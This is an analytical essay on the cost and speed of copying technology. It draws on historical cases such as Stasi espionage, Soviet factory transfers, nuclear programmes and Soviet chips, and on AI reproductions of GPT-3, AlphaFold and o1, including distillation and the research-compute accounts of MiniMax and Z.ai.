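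Spying looks cheaper than research if only its direct expenses are counted. The Stasi's science and technology division had about 260 full-time staff in 1988, but Glitz and Meyersson also found that espionage tended to displace East Germany's own research, so a full comparison would have to include the inventions the country lost as a result. The historian Kristie Macrakis considers the programme a failure because the secrecy of espionage clashed with the openness that science needs, while Glitz and Meyersson consider it a success because productivity still rose.

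### Soviet machines with and without teachers

In the 1950s, the Soviet Union agreed to help China build copies of whole Soviet factories. Each plant was supposed to get modern machinery, blueprints, and Soviet experts who would train its engineers, supervisors and technicians for about three years. Deliveries ran late, and in July 1960, as relations between the two governments broke down, the Soviet Union abruptly withdrew its experts and stopped sending equipment.

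*Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development* (Giorcelli and Li, 2026) follows 304 steel plants in this programme for four decades. When the aid stopped, 98 plants had received both machinery and training, 91 only machinery, and 115 neither. The plants that received neither kept using old Chinese equipment.

Luck largely determined which Chinese steel plants received Soviet machinery and training. Baotou, Tangshan and Taiyuan were each meant to have a copy of the same blast furnace plant in Volgograd, but a fire destroyed the furnace intended for Taiyuan. The Soviet experts set out late because their translators were slow to learn Chinese, and they had trained workers only at Baotou when they were called home. A visitor in the early 1960s found Baotou producing high-quality steel. At Tangshan, which had the same machinery, workers were copying Soviet designs without understanding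 them and scrapping an enormous amount of their output.

Plants that received only machinery produced 12 per cent more steel after seven years than plants that received nothing, but the advantage then shrank and was no longer statistically significant after 20 years. Training added another 8 per cent within two years, 19 per cent after 20 years and 49 per cent after 40. Giorcelli and Li found no significant differences between the three groups in output, workforce, location or growth before the transfers.

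The benefits of training probably lasted because engineers studied mathematics, physics and chemistry as well as how to run a furnace. In the 1960s and 1970s, when China was largely cut off from foreign technology, only the plants that had received training developed new steelmaking processes and replaced their Soviet machines as these became obsolete. After 1978, they also needed less Western equipment than the plants that had received only machinery.

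No plant received training without machinery, so the study can't show what training alone would have achieved. It also can't separate the effect of advice about a particular furnace from that of a general education in engineering. The plants operated in a planned economy, and none went out of business. In a competitive market, badly run plants might have closed, or hired trained engineers from better ones.

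The Soviet Union also taught willingly, unlike most technological leaders. If a plant with the original machines and blueprints lost its advantage within 20 years, a rival with only the blueprints would presumably have done worse.

### The TEA laser

The sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to copy the TEA laser, a type of gas laser developed at a Canadian defence laboratory in the late 1960s. In *The TEA Set* (1974), he reported that none of them had succeeded using written sources alone.

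Talking to someone who understood the laser but hadn't built one didn't help either. The scientists who succeeded had all been in contact with a laboratory that had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or staff who moved between laboratories, but some scientists who had such contact still failed.

Some people had the missing knowledge without realising it. Collins later described a physicist whose laser didn't work until he shortened certain electrical leads. Earlier builders had happened to keep theirs short and didn't realise that the length mattered, so they couldn't have written it down.

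Collins studied a small number of laboratories over a few years. None of them built a working TEA laser without contact with people who had already built one, but this doesn't prove that it was impossible. Some scientists also withheld details from competitors, so secrecy caused part of the difficulty. The difficulty didn't last, because companies began to sell TEA lasers and a laboratory could buy one without knowing how to build it.

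### Was the bomb's main secret that it could be made?

After 1945, people often said that the only real secret of the atomic bomb was that it worked, and that the United States had revealed this at Hiroshima. The reactions of German physicists held by Britain at Farm Hall, a country house, partly support this. They had worked on nuclear energy during the war without getting close to a bomb, and at first some of them refused to believe the news. About a week later, Werner Heisenberg explained the bomb's main principles fairly well in a lecture to his colleagues. He had not worked them out in years of research, and learning that a bomb was possible helped him do so.

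But understanding how a bomb works is a small part of making one. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that designers also rely on judgement they learn by working with experienced colleagues. They pointed out that later programmes generally took longer than the American one, even when they had a lot of information about it. The table gives approximate dates for the first five countries.

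| Country | Full programme began | First test | Years taken | Years after first US test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | July 1945 | 3 | – |
| Soviet Union | August 1945 | August 1949 | 4 | 4 |
| Britain | January 1947 | October 1952 | 6 | 7 |
| France | December 1954 | February 1960 | 5 | 15 |
| China | January 1955 | October 1964 | 10 | 19 |

Britain and the Soviet Union should have been the quickest to build an atomic bomb after the United States. British scientists had worked on the American project, and one of them, the physicist Klaus Fuchs, had given the Soviet Union a detailed account of the design. Soviet scientists had better ideas of their own but copied the American bomb first because they knew it would work.

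Britain took twice as long as the United States but spent far less, so these dates don't show that copying cost more than inventing. The United States spent about $2 billion and tried several ways of producing the nuclear material at once, because it was in a hurry and didn't know which would work. A follower can save a lot of money and still be slower if it starts with fewer factories, engineers and raw materials.

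The slow pace is also weak evidence that tacit knowledge matters. Most of the work in these early programmes went into producing fissile material, which requires large industrial plants however well the designers understand a bomb. Measuring the effect of tacit knowledge would require comparing programmes with similar resources but different access to experienced people. The Soviet and British programmes come closest, but they differed in too many other ways.

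Countries also waited to start. France tested its bomb nearly 15 years after the United States, and for more than nine of those years it had no full weapons programme. Many countries that could probably have built a bomb, such as Sweden, decided not to. A long lag may therefore mean that a follower lacked the motive, so it isn't a measure of how hard the bomb was to copy.

### Bostrom's list of technology races

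In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom compared when countries acquired several strategic technologies, including nuclear weapons, spaceflight and long-range missiles, as part of an argument about how large a lead an AI project might have. The table below lists the first two countries to reach each milestone, using the dates of well-documented tests and launches.

| Technology | Leader | Next country | Lag |
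|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, August 1953 | 9 months |
| Intercontinental missile, long-range flight | Soviet Union, August 1957 | United States, November 1958 | 15 months |
| Satellite | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, May 1961 | 1 month |
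| Missile with several independently aimed warheads, in service | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, about 1975 | about 5 years |

Some of these lags depend on what counts as the same achievement. The Soviet device of 1953 got only part of its power from fusion, and the Soviet Union didn't test a bomb comparable to the American type until November 1955, which makes the lag three years. Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth in April 1961. Alan Shepard's flight three weeks later lasted 15 minutes and didn't reach orbit, and John Glenn became the first American in orbit ten months after Gagarin.

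Few of the short lags can have resulted from imitation. The United States launched a satellite four months after Sputnik, but both governments had announced their satellite plans in 1955, two years before Sputnik. The Soviet launch made the Americans hurry, but they could not have designed and built a rocket from scratch in four months. Both sides' missile programmes had also drawn on German wartime rockets and engineers. The fission bomb is the clearest case of copying in the table, and its lag was one of the longest. This doesn't show that copying is slow, because the short lags are mostly between projects that were already running in parallel.

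### Have modern weapons become harder to copy?

*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, a 2019 article by Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli in *International Security*, argues that rising powers can no longer catch up in military technology as easily as they once did. Gilli and Gilli think weapons have become so complex that a country needs a great deal of specialised experience to copy one, even if it has stolen the plans.

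"Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet" (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) compares two attempts to match a leader's weapons. Before the First World War, Germany quickly matched Britain's new battleships. HMS *Dreadnought* entered service in December 1906 and the first German equivalent in October 1909. German shipyards and steelworks could draw on much of their civilian experience. China, by contrast, had decades to study American stealth fighters and is widely believed to have stolen information about them. Its J-20 entered service in 2017, about 11 years after the American F-22, and the early aircraft used Russian engines because China had trouble making suitable ones.

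Engines illustrate the argument. A spy can copy a drawing of a turbine blade, but making a blade that survives thousands of hours of extreme heat and stress depends on the alloy, the casting and many small adjustments on the factory floor. Civilian factories offer less help than German steelworks did, because few of them make anything similar.

Michael Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh published critical replies in the same journal. The choice of cases is open to question because a stealth fighter is among the hardest weapons to make, and China did much better with missiles and warships. A follower also doesn't have to copy a weapon to counter it. If long-range missiles can destroy a fighter's airfields, matching the fighter matters less.

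The two cases also differ in more than complexity. Germany in 1906 was already one of the world's leading industrial countries, while China was poor for much of its attempt to catch up. If China now catches up quickly in engines, its earlier delay may have been due more to its level of development than to a permanent change in technology. Gilli and Gilli's argument would be stronger if rich countries with good engineers also found modern weapons harder to copy than old ones.

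### Copying Western chips

The Soviet Union decided early on to copy Western chips. In *Chip War* (2022), the historian Chris Miller describes how a Soviet student brought home a Texas Instruments chip in the early 1960s. Alexander Shokin, the official in charge of the electronics industry, told an engineer to copy it exactly within three months.

The policy made sense for many other products, but Miller argues that it was a mistake for chips because they improved so fast. Engineers could take a chip apart and trace its circuits, but they could learn little from it about the purity of the chemicals or the settings of the machines used to make it. By the time they had worked these out and could mass-produce the chip, Western firms were selling a better one.

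In the late 1960s, the Soviet Union and its allies chose to build computers compatible with the IBM 360, which had gone on sale a few years before. Macrakis, cited by Glitz and Meyersson, found that East German engineers had taken apart and studied more than a dozen Western computers by 1970, and that the state firm Robotron was making 80 to 100 computers a year by 1973. IBM had already announced the 360's successor in 1970.

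Stolen documents did not enable East Germany to catch up in making one-megabit memory chips. The optics and electronics firm Carl Zeiss Jena asked the Stasi for documents and samples in November 1986, when Japanese firms were already mass-producing such chips. Informants delivered information on manufacturing, a sample chip and the production technology during 1988.

Electronics was by far the biggest target of East German espionage, with about 100,000 items of information. The theft helped the industry, but its productivity in 1989 was still only about 19 per cent of the West German level. In Glitz and Meyersson's simulation, it would have been about 15 per cent without espionage.

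This makes it hard to say that copying caused the failure. The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth* (2017) claims that Soviet acquisitions often led to technical dead ends, but gives no figures. Soviet chip designers might have done better with their own designs, as Miller suggests, but they would still have had poor equipment, no access to Western suppliers and few civilian customers. The strongest argument against the policy is that it ruled out overtaking the leader, because engineers ordered to reproduce existing chips would not develop new ones and had little chance to learn how.

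### What makes a copy cheap

Written knowledge was most useful when someone had an interest in making it clear. Large Japanese mills taught their workers from translated catalogues and instructions by Platt Brothers, a British maker of spinning machinery. Platt had good reason to explain its machines well because it wanted to sell more of them. Scientists who publish a result have less reason to explain it in full if their readers are competitors, and a company that keeps its process secret has none. So the number of documents a follower can get is a poor guide to how much they will help.

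Complexity makes copying harder mainly when many parts have to work together. If each part of a copied product has a 99 per cent chance of being right, a product with ten parts has a 90 per cent chance of working, but one with 300 parts has only a 5 per cent chance. Engineers can avoid much of this problem if they can test each part separately. The problem is much worse when a fault appears only in the finished product, as with the TEA laser, because the follower doesn't know where to look.

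A follower can also buy what it finds difficult to make. Japanese mills could import British machines, and early J-20s flew with Russian engines. This is quick and cheap as long as the supplier is willing to sell. Chinese steel plants suddenly lost their supplier in 1960, and Western export controls kept East German chipmakers from buying the equipment they needed. A cost ratio based on a copy with imported parts would be much too low for a follower that has to make everything itself.

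As in the growth models, the same delay leaves a follower further behind when the leader is improving quickly. A factory that takes five years to copy a process has 91 per cent of the leader's performance if the leader improves by 2 per cent a year. If the leader's performance instead doubles every two years, as it roughly did with chips, the factory has 18 per cent. Japan benefited from copying textile technology that was decades old and changing slowly. By 1910, its modern spinning and weaving mills got almost as much output from each unit of capital as British mills did.

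How far a follower can lag and still benefit depends on what it wants the technology for. An outdated memory chip is hard to sell when customers can buy a better and cheaper one. But China's first nuclear test in 1964 changed how other governments had to treat the country, even though the United States had tested its first bomb 19 years earlier and had far more advanced weapons.

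## AI results that other teams reproduced

AI developers often show what a system can do before they explain how they built it, so their rivals start with a demonstration and any hints that came with it. Three leading results have well-documented reproductions. In May 2020, OpenAI described GPT-3, a language model that could attempt many tasks after seeing only a few examples. Late that year, the Google subsidiary DeepMind showed that AlphaFold 2 could predict the shapes of proteins far more accurately than any other program. In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, the first reasoning model.

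The months in the table start at the leader's announcement. Relative compute is the number of arithmetic operations in the follower's final training run divided by the number in the leader's, so it doesn't account for prices.

| Leader's result | Follower's result | Months to a finished model | Months to publication | Relative compute | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Gopher (DeepMind) | 7 | 18 | about 2 | Better |
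| GPT-3 | GPT-NeoX-20B (EleutherAI) | 20 | 20 | 0.3 | Clearly worse |
| GPT-3 | OPT-175B (Meta) | 19 | 23 | 1.4 | Similar |
| AlphaFold 2 | RoseTTAFold (University of Washington) | under 6 | 7 | perhaps 0.5 | Near, but worse |
| o1 | R1 (DeepSeek) | unknown | 4 | perhaps 0.1 | Similar |

### GPT-3

Ben Cottier collected most of the evidence on GPT-3 for Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies from 2022. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper gave the model's size, main settings and scores, and an earlier paper described how performance improved with scale. OpenAI did not release the weights or the training software. Cottier thinks the main obstacle for a follower was the cost of chips, followed by a shortage of people who could train such a large model, and that data and ideas were not serious obstacles.

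DeepMind finished Gopher, a better model than GPT-3, seven months after GPT-3, but its work probably didn't begin with GPT-3. Geoffrey Irving, one of Gopher's developers, told Cottier that DeepMind had begun scaling up language models soon after he arrived from OpenAI in October 2019. GPT-3 gave DeepMind more reason to continue. Google's own researchers also had the chips and the engineers, yet they took about 18 months to surpass GPT-3 with PaLM. Cottier attributes this delay to a lack of interest in scaling language models, which GPT-3 seems to have changed only slowly.

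Meta's OPT-175B is the clearest case of deliberate copying. In *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) explain that they wanted to match GPT-3's size and performance so that outside researchers could study such a model. They took most of its settings from OpenAI's paper. The final run lasted from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022, according to *OPT 175B*, a page of technical notes on the model. Cottier estimated that the whole project took 78 days to produce the finished model. Meta published four months later. Most of the 23-month lag therefore passed before Meta started, so it reflects when Meta wanted such a model more than how long copying took.

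The work was still difficult with a published recipe. Zhang and colleagues restarted the run by hand at least 35 times after hardware failures, and they took more than 100 machines out of service in two months. Sometimes the model's errors suddenly shot up, and the team had to return to a saved version and make it learn in smaller steps. At the speed the chips reached, the calculation should have taken

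4.3 × 10²³ operations ÷ (992 chips × 1.47 × 10¹⁴ operations a second) ≈ 2.9 million seconds,

or about 34 days. It took nearly twice that. OpenAI's paper was little help with broken machines, but Meta released its logbook, so the next team could learn from its troubles.

OPT-175B roughly matched GPT-3 on 10 of 16 language tasks and did worse on three. The results on the other three are hard to interpret, partly because one task had only 56 questions. When both models were given a few worked examples first, OPT-175B fell slightly further behind GPT-3.

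EleutherAI, an independent research collective formed to reproduce GPT-3, made the other explicit attempt and fell short. In January 2022 it finished GPT-NeoX-20B, which had about a ninth as many parameters as GPT-3 and performed clearly worse. A cloud company had lent it chips for free, and the project's main contributor thought the team was short of chips more than skill. The attempt still helped Meta, which trained OPT partly on the Pile, a public collection of text that EleutherAI had put together.

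### Why the copy of GPT-3 was cheap

Cottier estimates that the final training run cost $12 million for OpenAI's GPT-3 and $1.7 million for Meta's OPT-175B, with 90 per cent ranges of $5–33 million and $1.5–2.3 million. By these central estimates, Meta spent about 14 per cent as much as OpenAI, even though it used more computation, at 4.3 × 10²³ operations against about 3.1 × 10²³. The lower cost is therefore not evidence that imitation reduced the amount of computation needed.

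Meta's run cost less because each dollar bought more arithmetic. OpenAI's chips had a peak speed of 125 trillion operations a second, and its run seems to have used about 21 per cent of that, or 26 trillion. Meta's newer chips had a peak of 312 trillion and reached 147 trillion. Since the two kinds cost about the same to rent, Meta got 5.6 times as much arithmetic for its money. Better software accounts for some of this, but the newer chip also had more than twice the memory, which makes it easier to use more of a chip's peak speed. Cottier concludes that better chips were the main reason for the lower cost. The remaining unexplained difference is well within the uncertainty of the $12 million estimate.

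If both companies had used the same chips equally well, Meta's final run would have cost about 1.4 times as much as OpenAI's. OpenAI could have achieved most of Meta's saving by waiting 18 months.

A follower should save mainly on experiments, but we can't tell from Cottier's estimates whether Meta did. He estimates that the compute for the whole project, including trial and error, cost $49 million for GPT-3 and $6 million for Meta's OPT-175B. He had no record of either company's experiments, so he assumed that each project used about three times as much compute as its final run. The difference between the two totals therefore comes almost entirely from the difference between the final runs.

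Cottier also worked out how much a follower's skill matters. His formula for the compute budget is

B = K × Q × C × D / U

where Q is the number of operations in the final run and C is the listed rental price per operation at full speed. D is the share of that price the team actually pays, U is the share of peak speed it achieves, and K is the ratio of the project's total compute to that of the final run. For a copy of GPT-3 in 2022, Q × C was about $0.8 million. A leading laboratory with its own chips might have had a D of 0.3, a U of 0.5 and a K of 2, for a total of about $1 million. A less experienced team renting its chips might have had 0.63, 0.3 and 5, for a total of about $8.6 million.

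That is a ninefold difference between two followers copying the same model from the same paper. The numbers are Cottier's judgements, and he was only 70 per cent confident in his conclusion from them. But they fit the other evidence on absorptive capacity and the list of teams that succeeded. He found 13 models similar to GPT-3 by September 2022, and as far as he could tell, well-funded AI companies developed all of them, sometimes with a university or a state agency.

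### AlphaFold 2 and its successors

In CASP, a contest held every two years, research groups use their programs to predict the shapes of proteins that experimenters have measured but not yet published. DeepMind won easily in 2020 with AlphaFold 2. It described the program's general design in a 30-minute talk, but shared no code and didn't say when other scientists could use the program.

Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021), in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*, list five things they learned from DeepMind's presentation of AlphaFold 2. The system worked directly from the sequences of related proteins instead of statistics about them. It used attention, a technique that lets distant parts of the input affect each other. It passed information back and forth between the sequence and a map of distances within the protein, and then refined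 the three-dimensional coordinates directly. DeepMind trained all these parts together.

The University of Washington team tried different combinations of the five. It still had to work out how the parts should exchange information, and tested many arrangements before one worked well. It got the best results after adding its own idea, a third track that handled the three-dimensional structure alongside the other two. By 15 May 2021 the program, RoseTTAFold, was taking part in a continuous public test, where it beat all the other servers. The team published on 15 July, the same day as DeepMind.

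These followers were unusually well prepared, because they had worked on the same problem for years and had come second to DeepMind in the 2020 contest. A team without that experience might have gained much less from the same talk.

UW Medicine's own announcement, *Accurate protein structure prediction now accessible to all*, claims that the university's team had "largely recreated" DeepMind's performance. Epoch AI read average scores on the contest's proteins off a published chart, with 80.3 for the team's RoseTTAFold and 90.2 for DeepMind's AlphaFold 2. A perfect match would score 100, so RoseTTAFold fell short by about twice as much as AlphaFold 2. Part of this gap may reflect limited computing resources rather than missing knowledge. Baek and colleagues point out that DeepMind had used several chips for days on a single prediction, while RoseTTAFold took about ten minutes on one chip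 after a search of about an hour and a half. They also lacked the memory to train larger models.

Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold took about half as much compute to train as AlphaFold 2. That estimate implies that the chips used to train RoseTTAFold had a peak speed of about 30 trillion operations a second, but they can reach 125 trillion on some kinds of arithmetic. RoseTTAFold may therefore have used as much compute as AlphaFold 2, or more.

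Followers came closer once they had DeepMind's full paper. DeepMind had released the code for running AlphaFold 2 but not for training it, so a project called OpenFold wrote its own. *OpenProteinSet* reports that on 90 structures from the next contest, the retrained model averaged 73.8 on another accuracy score, against 74.6 for the original, a difference that could easily be chance. The reproduction wasn't fully independent, because training from scratch was too expensive and the team used DeepMind's weights to generate some of the training data.

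Another team focused on speed. *FastFold* (2022) reports cutting AlphaFold's training time from 11 days to 67 hours but its cost by only about 20 per cent, so a follower can save a lot of time without saving much money.

In May 2024, DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs published AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins bind to other molecules. Their paper described the design, but Elofsson notes in *AlphaFold3 at CASP16* that they at first offered the program only through a website for non-commercial users. Before the end of the year, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) released an open version, Boltz-1, which MIT News described as "at the level of AlphaFold3". Independent tests were less favourable. *Benchmarking AlphaFold and related deep learning approaches* compared AlphaFold 3 with Boltz-1 and another follower, Chai-1, on three kinds of immune-system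 complex, and AlphaFold 3 generally did better on all three.

A larger consortium released its own reconstruction, OpenFold3, on 28 October 2025, according to Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*. *STORM* (2026) reports that a later version took 14 days to train on 256 chips, or 86,016 chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 to $3 per chip-hour, the final run cost about $170,000 to $260,000. A university could afford that, although the figure excludes salaries and experiments. Followers are still releasing new versions. *Beyond AlphaFold 3*, a comparison of such programs, includes Protenix-v2, which ByteDance released with its weights in April 2026.

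### Reasoning models

When OpenAI announced o1, it disclosed that it had trained the model to reason at length before replying, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. It also showed that accuracy improved with more training and more time to think. It did not publish the details of its method, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own model, R1, with the weights and a paper on the method. By DeepSeek's own figures, R1 scored 79.8 per cent on AIME, a mathematics competition, against 79.2 for o1, and 71.5 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, against 75.7 for o1.

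Nobody outside DeepSeek knows when work on R1 began. In February 2024, seven months before OpenAI announced o1, DeepSeek published GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method it later used for R1. So it was at least working on something similar, and the four months between o1's announcement and R1's release may cover only the last part of a longer project. OpenAI had presumably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so DeepSeek's lag was probably longer than four months.

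The fastest reported reproduction is known only by word of mouth. Epoch AI's essay relays a claim that Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, reimplemented the method within about two weeks of the announcement. The essay describes this as plausible, but no document supports it. Anthropic didn't release a reasoning model until February 2025, but the claim could still be true, since a research team can get a method to work long before the company has a product to sell.

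Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and speculatively guesses 4 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's o1. The guess assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o, an earlier model, and that teaching it to reason added little computation. If so, almost all of the tenfold difference comes from training the general-purpose models on which R1 and o1 were built. The comparison would then show that DeepSeek trained its base model with relatively little computation, but not how much computation it saved by knowing about o1.

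### Training on a stronger model's outputs

Followers can also try to copy the model's abilities through distillation. In an early experiment, described in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. People who compared the answers rated the copies as competitive with the original. But on standard tests the copies closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT, except on tasks that the training examples covered well. They had learned its confident, well-organised style but not its knowledge. The researchers concluded that a follower would do better to start from a stronger base model.

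DeepSeek's experiments with R1 went much better. It trained several existing models from the Chinese company Alibaba, called Qwen2.5, on about 800,000 examples generated with R1. Epoch AI gives the results, where MATH is another set of mathematics problems:

| Model | Parameters used at a time | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
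| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

How much of R1's performance a distilled model keeps depends heavily on the test. The smallest model kept 86 per cent of R1's score on MATH but only 36 per cent on AIME, and on GPQA it did little better than the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Epoch AI finds that distillation cut the pre-training compute needed for a given score by a factor of several on GPQA and of hundreds or more on MATH. Someone who looked only at MATH would badly overestimate what a follower can gain from distillation.

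The results are better than in 2023, perhaps because the base models were much stronger and the examples included the reasoning as well as the answer. DeepSeek also focused on mathematics, code and science, where reasoning may matter more than factual knowledge.

The extra training cost almost nothing. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations for each parameter and each token, a token being a word or part of one. The examples came to about 4 billion tokens, so one pass through them with the 32-billion-parameter model took

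6 × 32 billion × 4 billion ≈ 8 × 10²⁰ operations.

But Alibaba had already trained the Qwen2.5 models on about 18 trillion tokens, which by the same rule took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations for this model, nearly as many as Epoch AI estimates for R1 itself. The follower saved a great deal of computation because Alibaba had given the base model away, and would have saved very little at this size if it had needed to train its own.

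Newer experiments have the same accounting problem. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) reports that distilling a model of 8 billion parameters takes less than 0.1 per cent of the compute needed to train one from scratch. The figure is so low that it presumably excludes the compute used to train the teacher and the student's original training. *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026) reports a smaller saving. Its small models were distilled from an 8-billion-parameter teacher and took between a tenth and a half as much compute as comparable models from other developers. The 1.5-billion-parameter version took 0.8 × 10²² operations, compared with 1.7 × 10²² and 5.6 × 10²² for two slightly larger models from other developers.

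Training the teacher had taken 37 × 10²² floating-point operations, far more than the whole family of small models. A team that had to train the teacher first would have used less compute by training the small models separately. Distillation saves compute for the next team because someone else has already trained the teacher.

Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation can make a follower's compute several times more effective if the follower wants broad ability. The guess is based on a few imperfect comparisons. Olmo 3, an open model whose developers used some distillation, beat other open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, but other improvements contributed too. OpenAI's "mini" models are probably several times smaller than the models OpenAI distilled them from, and people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 per cent of the time. But the mini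 models often do worse on questions that require a lot of factual knowledge.

The essay gives other reasons for caution. Developers may tune a distilled model to the tests used to judge it. A leader can also keep its best model for itself or for chosen customers, leaving followers nothing to learn from. Followers probably still need their own reinforcement learning to reason well across many kinds of task. Getting enough examples seems less of a problem. Anthropic accused MiniMax of collecting more than 10 million exchanges with its Claude models, which might come to 100 billion tokens, 25 times what DeepSeek used.

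Even a large saving on final training runs may reduce a follower's total research compute only slightly. Suppose those runs use a tenth of the total, as Denain and Wu estimated for OpenAI. If distillation cuts the compute they need by four-fifths and changes nothing else, the total falls by 8 per cent. To save much more, the follower would also have to run fewer experiments.

### How much it helps to know that something works

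Cottier made the only direct estimates of how much GPT-3's announcement sped up other teams. His best guess is that it brought forward the work of DeepMind and Google by six months, with a 90 per cent range of one to 18 months. He also thinks that if OpenAI hadn't published its papers, it would have taken about six months for anyone else to build such a model or discover how performance improves with scale. These are informed guesses, based on conversations with researchers and on how far GPT-3 was ahead of the trend in training compute. They cover the effect of everything OpenAI published, so just knowing that the approach worked probably saved other teams less than six months.

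Knowing that the goal was possible may have helped more with protein structures. The Washington team had worked on the problem for years, and within six months of DeepMind's talk it had greatly improved on its previous best. But the team learned five features of the design at the same time as it learned that the goal was possible, and nobody can tell how it would have done without them.

More disclosure did not shorten the lag. OpenAI described GPT-3 in detail, and the first successful deliberate copy took 23 months. It revealed much less about o1, which DeepSeek matched in four months. By 2024 far more companies had the chips, the engineers and the desire to compete. DeepSeek's earlier work on reinforcement learning probably also mattered more than anything it learned from OpenAI's announcement.

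A cleaner test began on 10 February 2026, when Isomorphic Labs, the company behind AlphaFold 3's commercial use, published *Accurate Predictions of Novel Biomolecular Interactions with IsoDDE* (2026), which presents the results of a new system for drug discovery. The company kept the method secret, and Scientific American quotes the complaint that "we know nothing of the details". The company's own results show the system more than doubling AlphaFold 3's score of 23 per cent on one measure, according to a press report carried by Patsnap Synapse. In the same report, the bioengineer James Fraser expected other groups to need time to catch up, and probably hints about Isomorphic's method. If they match the system without hints, that would be good evidence that followers can catch up using only a demonstration and their own research.

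Successful copies make a follower's chances look better than they are, because failed attempts rarely become public. A company that spent millions on a copy that didn't work would have had no reason to tell anyone. EleutherAI worked in the open, so outsiders know that it fell short of GPT-3. When Cottier asked one of its founders about other attempts, the founder mentioned only two, a Russian and a Japanese model, both much smaller and weaker than GPT-3.

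Counting only successful copies makes copying look cheaper and more likely to work than it is. Suppose ten teams each spend $5 million trying to copy a result, and four succeed. If only the successes are published, readers see four copies at $5 million each. But the ten teams spent $50 million in total, or $12.5 million per successful copy, and a team deciding whether to try has a 40 per cent chance of success. Researchers also tend to study famous results that somebody managed to reproduce, so they are less likely to study a breakthrough that rivals tried and failed to match.

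## AI company accounts

Most of the costs in the reproductions were for final training runs. A follower's other spending is harder to find out because AI companies seldom publish accounts. But two Chinese followers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to disclose their spending on research compute when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026.

### Where the research compute went

Denain and Wu used these filings, in March 2026, to check whether OpenAI was unusual in spending only about a tenth of its research compute budget on final runs. The filings don't give the cost of each model, so they estimated it from the number of operations in the final run:

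cost = operations ÷ (peak operations a second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Denain and Wu assumed that most training runs chips at 15 to 35 per cent of their peak speed, and that each chip costs $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. On chips with a peak of 989 trillion operations a second, a run of 10²⁴ operations could then cost between $1.2 million and $5.6 million. They added up the cost of the runs for each company's models and compared the total with the company's spending on research compute in a period one quarter earlier, because a company pays for a model's development some months before releasing it.

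The last two columns of the table follow from the others.

| Company | Spending period | Research compute | Share for final runs | Final runs | Other research compute per $1 of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million | $9.40 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million | $3.40 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million | $7.10 |

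MiniMax's share depends heavily on a video generator called Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu's central estimate for the cost of its final run is $18 million, but they think it could have been anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2 per cent, with a 90 per cent range of 6.4 to 23.5 per cent. That is probably too low, because the total still includes the company's research on Hailuo.

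The choice of period also matters when spending is rising fast. A separate Epoch AI table lists Z.ai's research compute spending as $183 million for the first half of 2025. If both tables count the same things, Z.ai spent only $33 million in the previous half-year, so moving the period by a quarter could change its share a lot. The same table lists $142 million for MiniMax in the first nine months of 2025, slightly more than Denain and Wu give for the full twelve months ending that September. Epoch AI doesn't explain the difference.

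These are also shares of spending. The shares of computation are probably different, because chips sit idle more often during experiments, while engineers fix bugs or wait for the next job. If experiments reach half the utilisation of final runs, a final run that accounts for 10 per cent of spending does about 18 per cent of the computation.

### How much a follower could skip

A follower that reproduced OpenAI's 2024 models without running any experiments would still have to pay for the final training runs, which made up about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute spending. With the same prices and algorithms, the follower's compute bill would therefore be at least about a tenth of OpenAI's. To spend less, it would have to make the final runs cheaper, for instance through distillation or newer chips.

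The two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, still spent most of their research compute budgets on things other than final training runs, about 77 per cent at MiniMax and 88 per cent at Z.ai. If followers can learn from the leader which ideas work, final runs should take up a larger share of their budgets than of the leader's. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai's share is similar to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu don't draw a firm conclusion from three companies.

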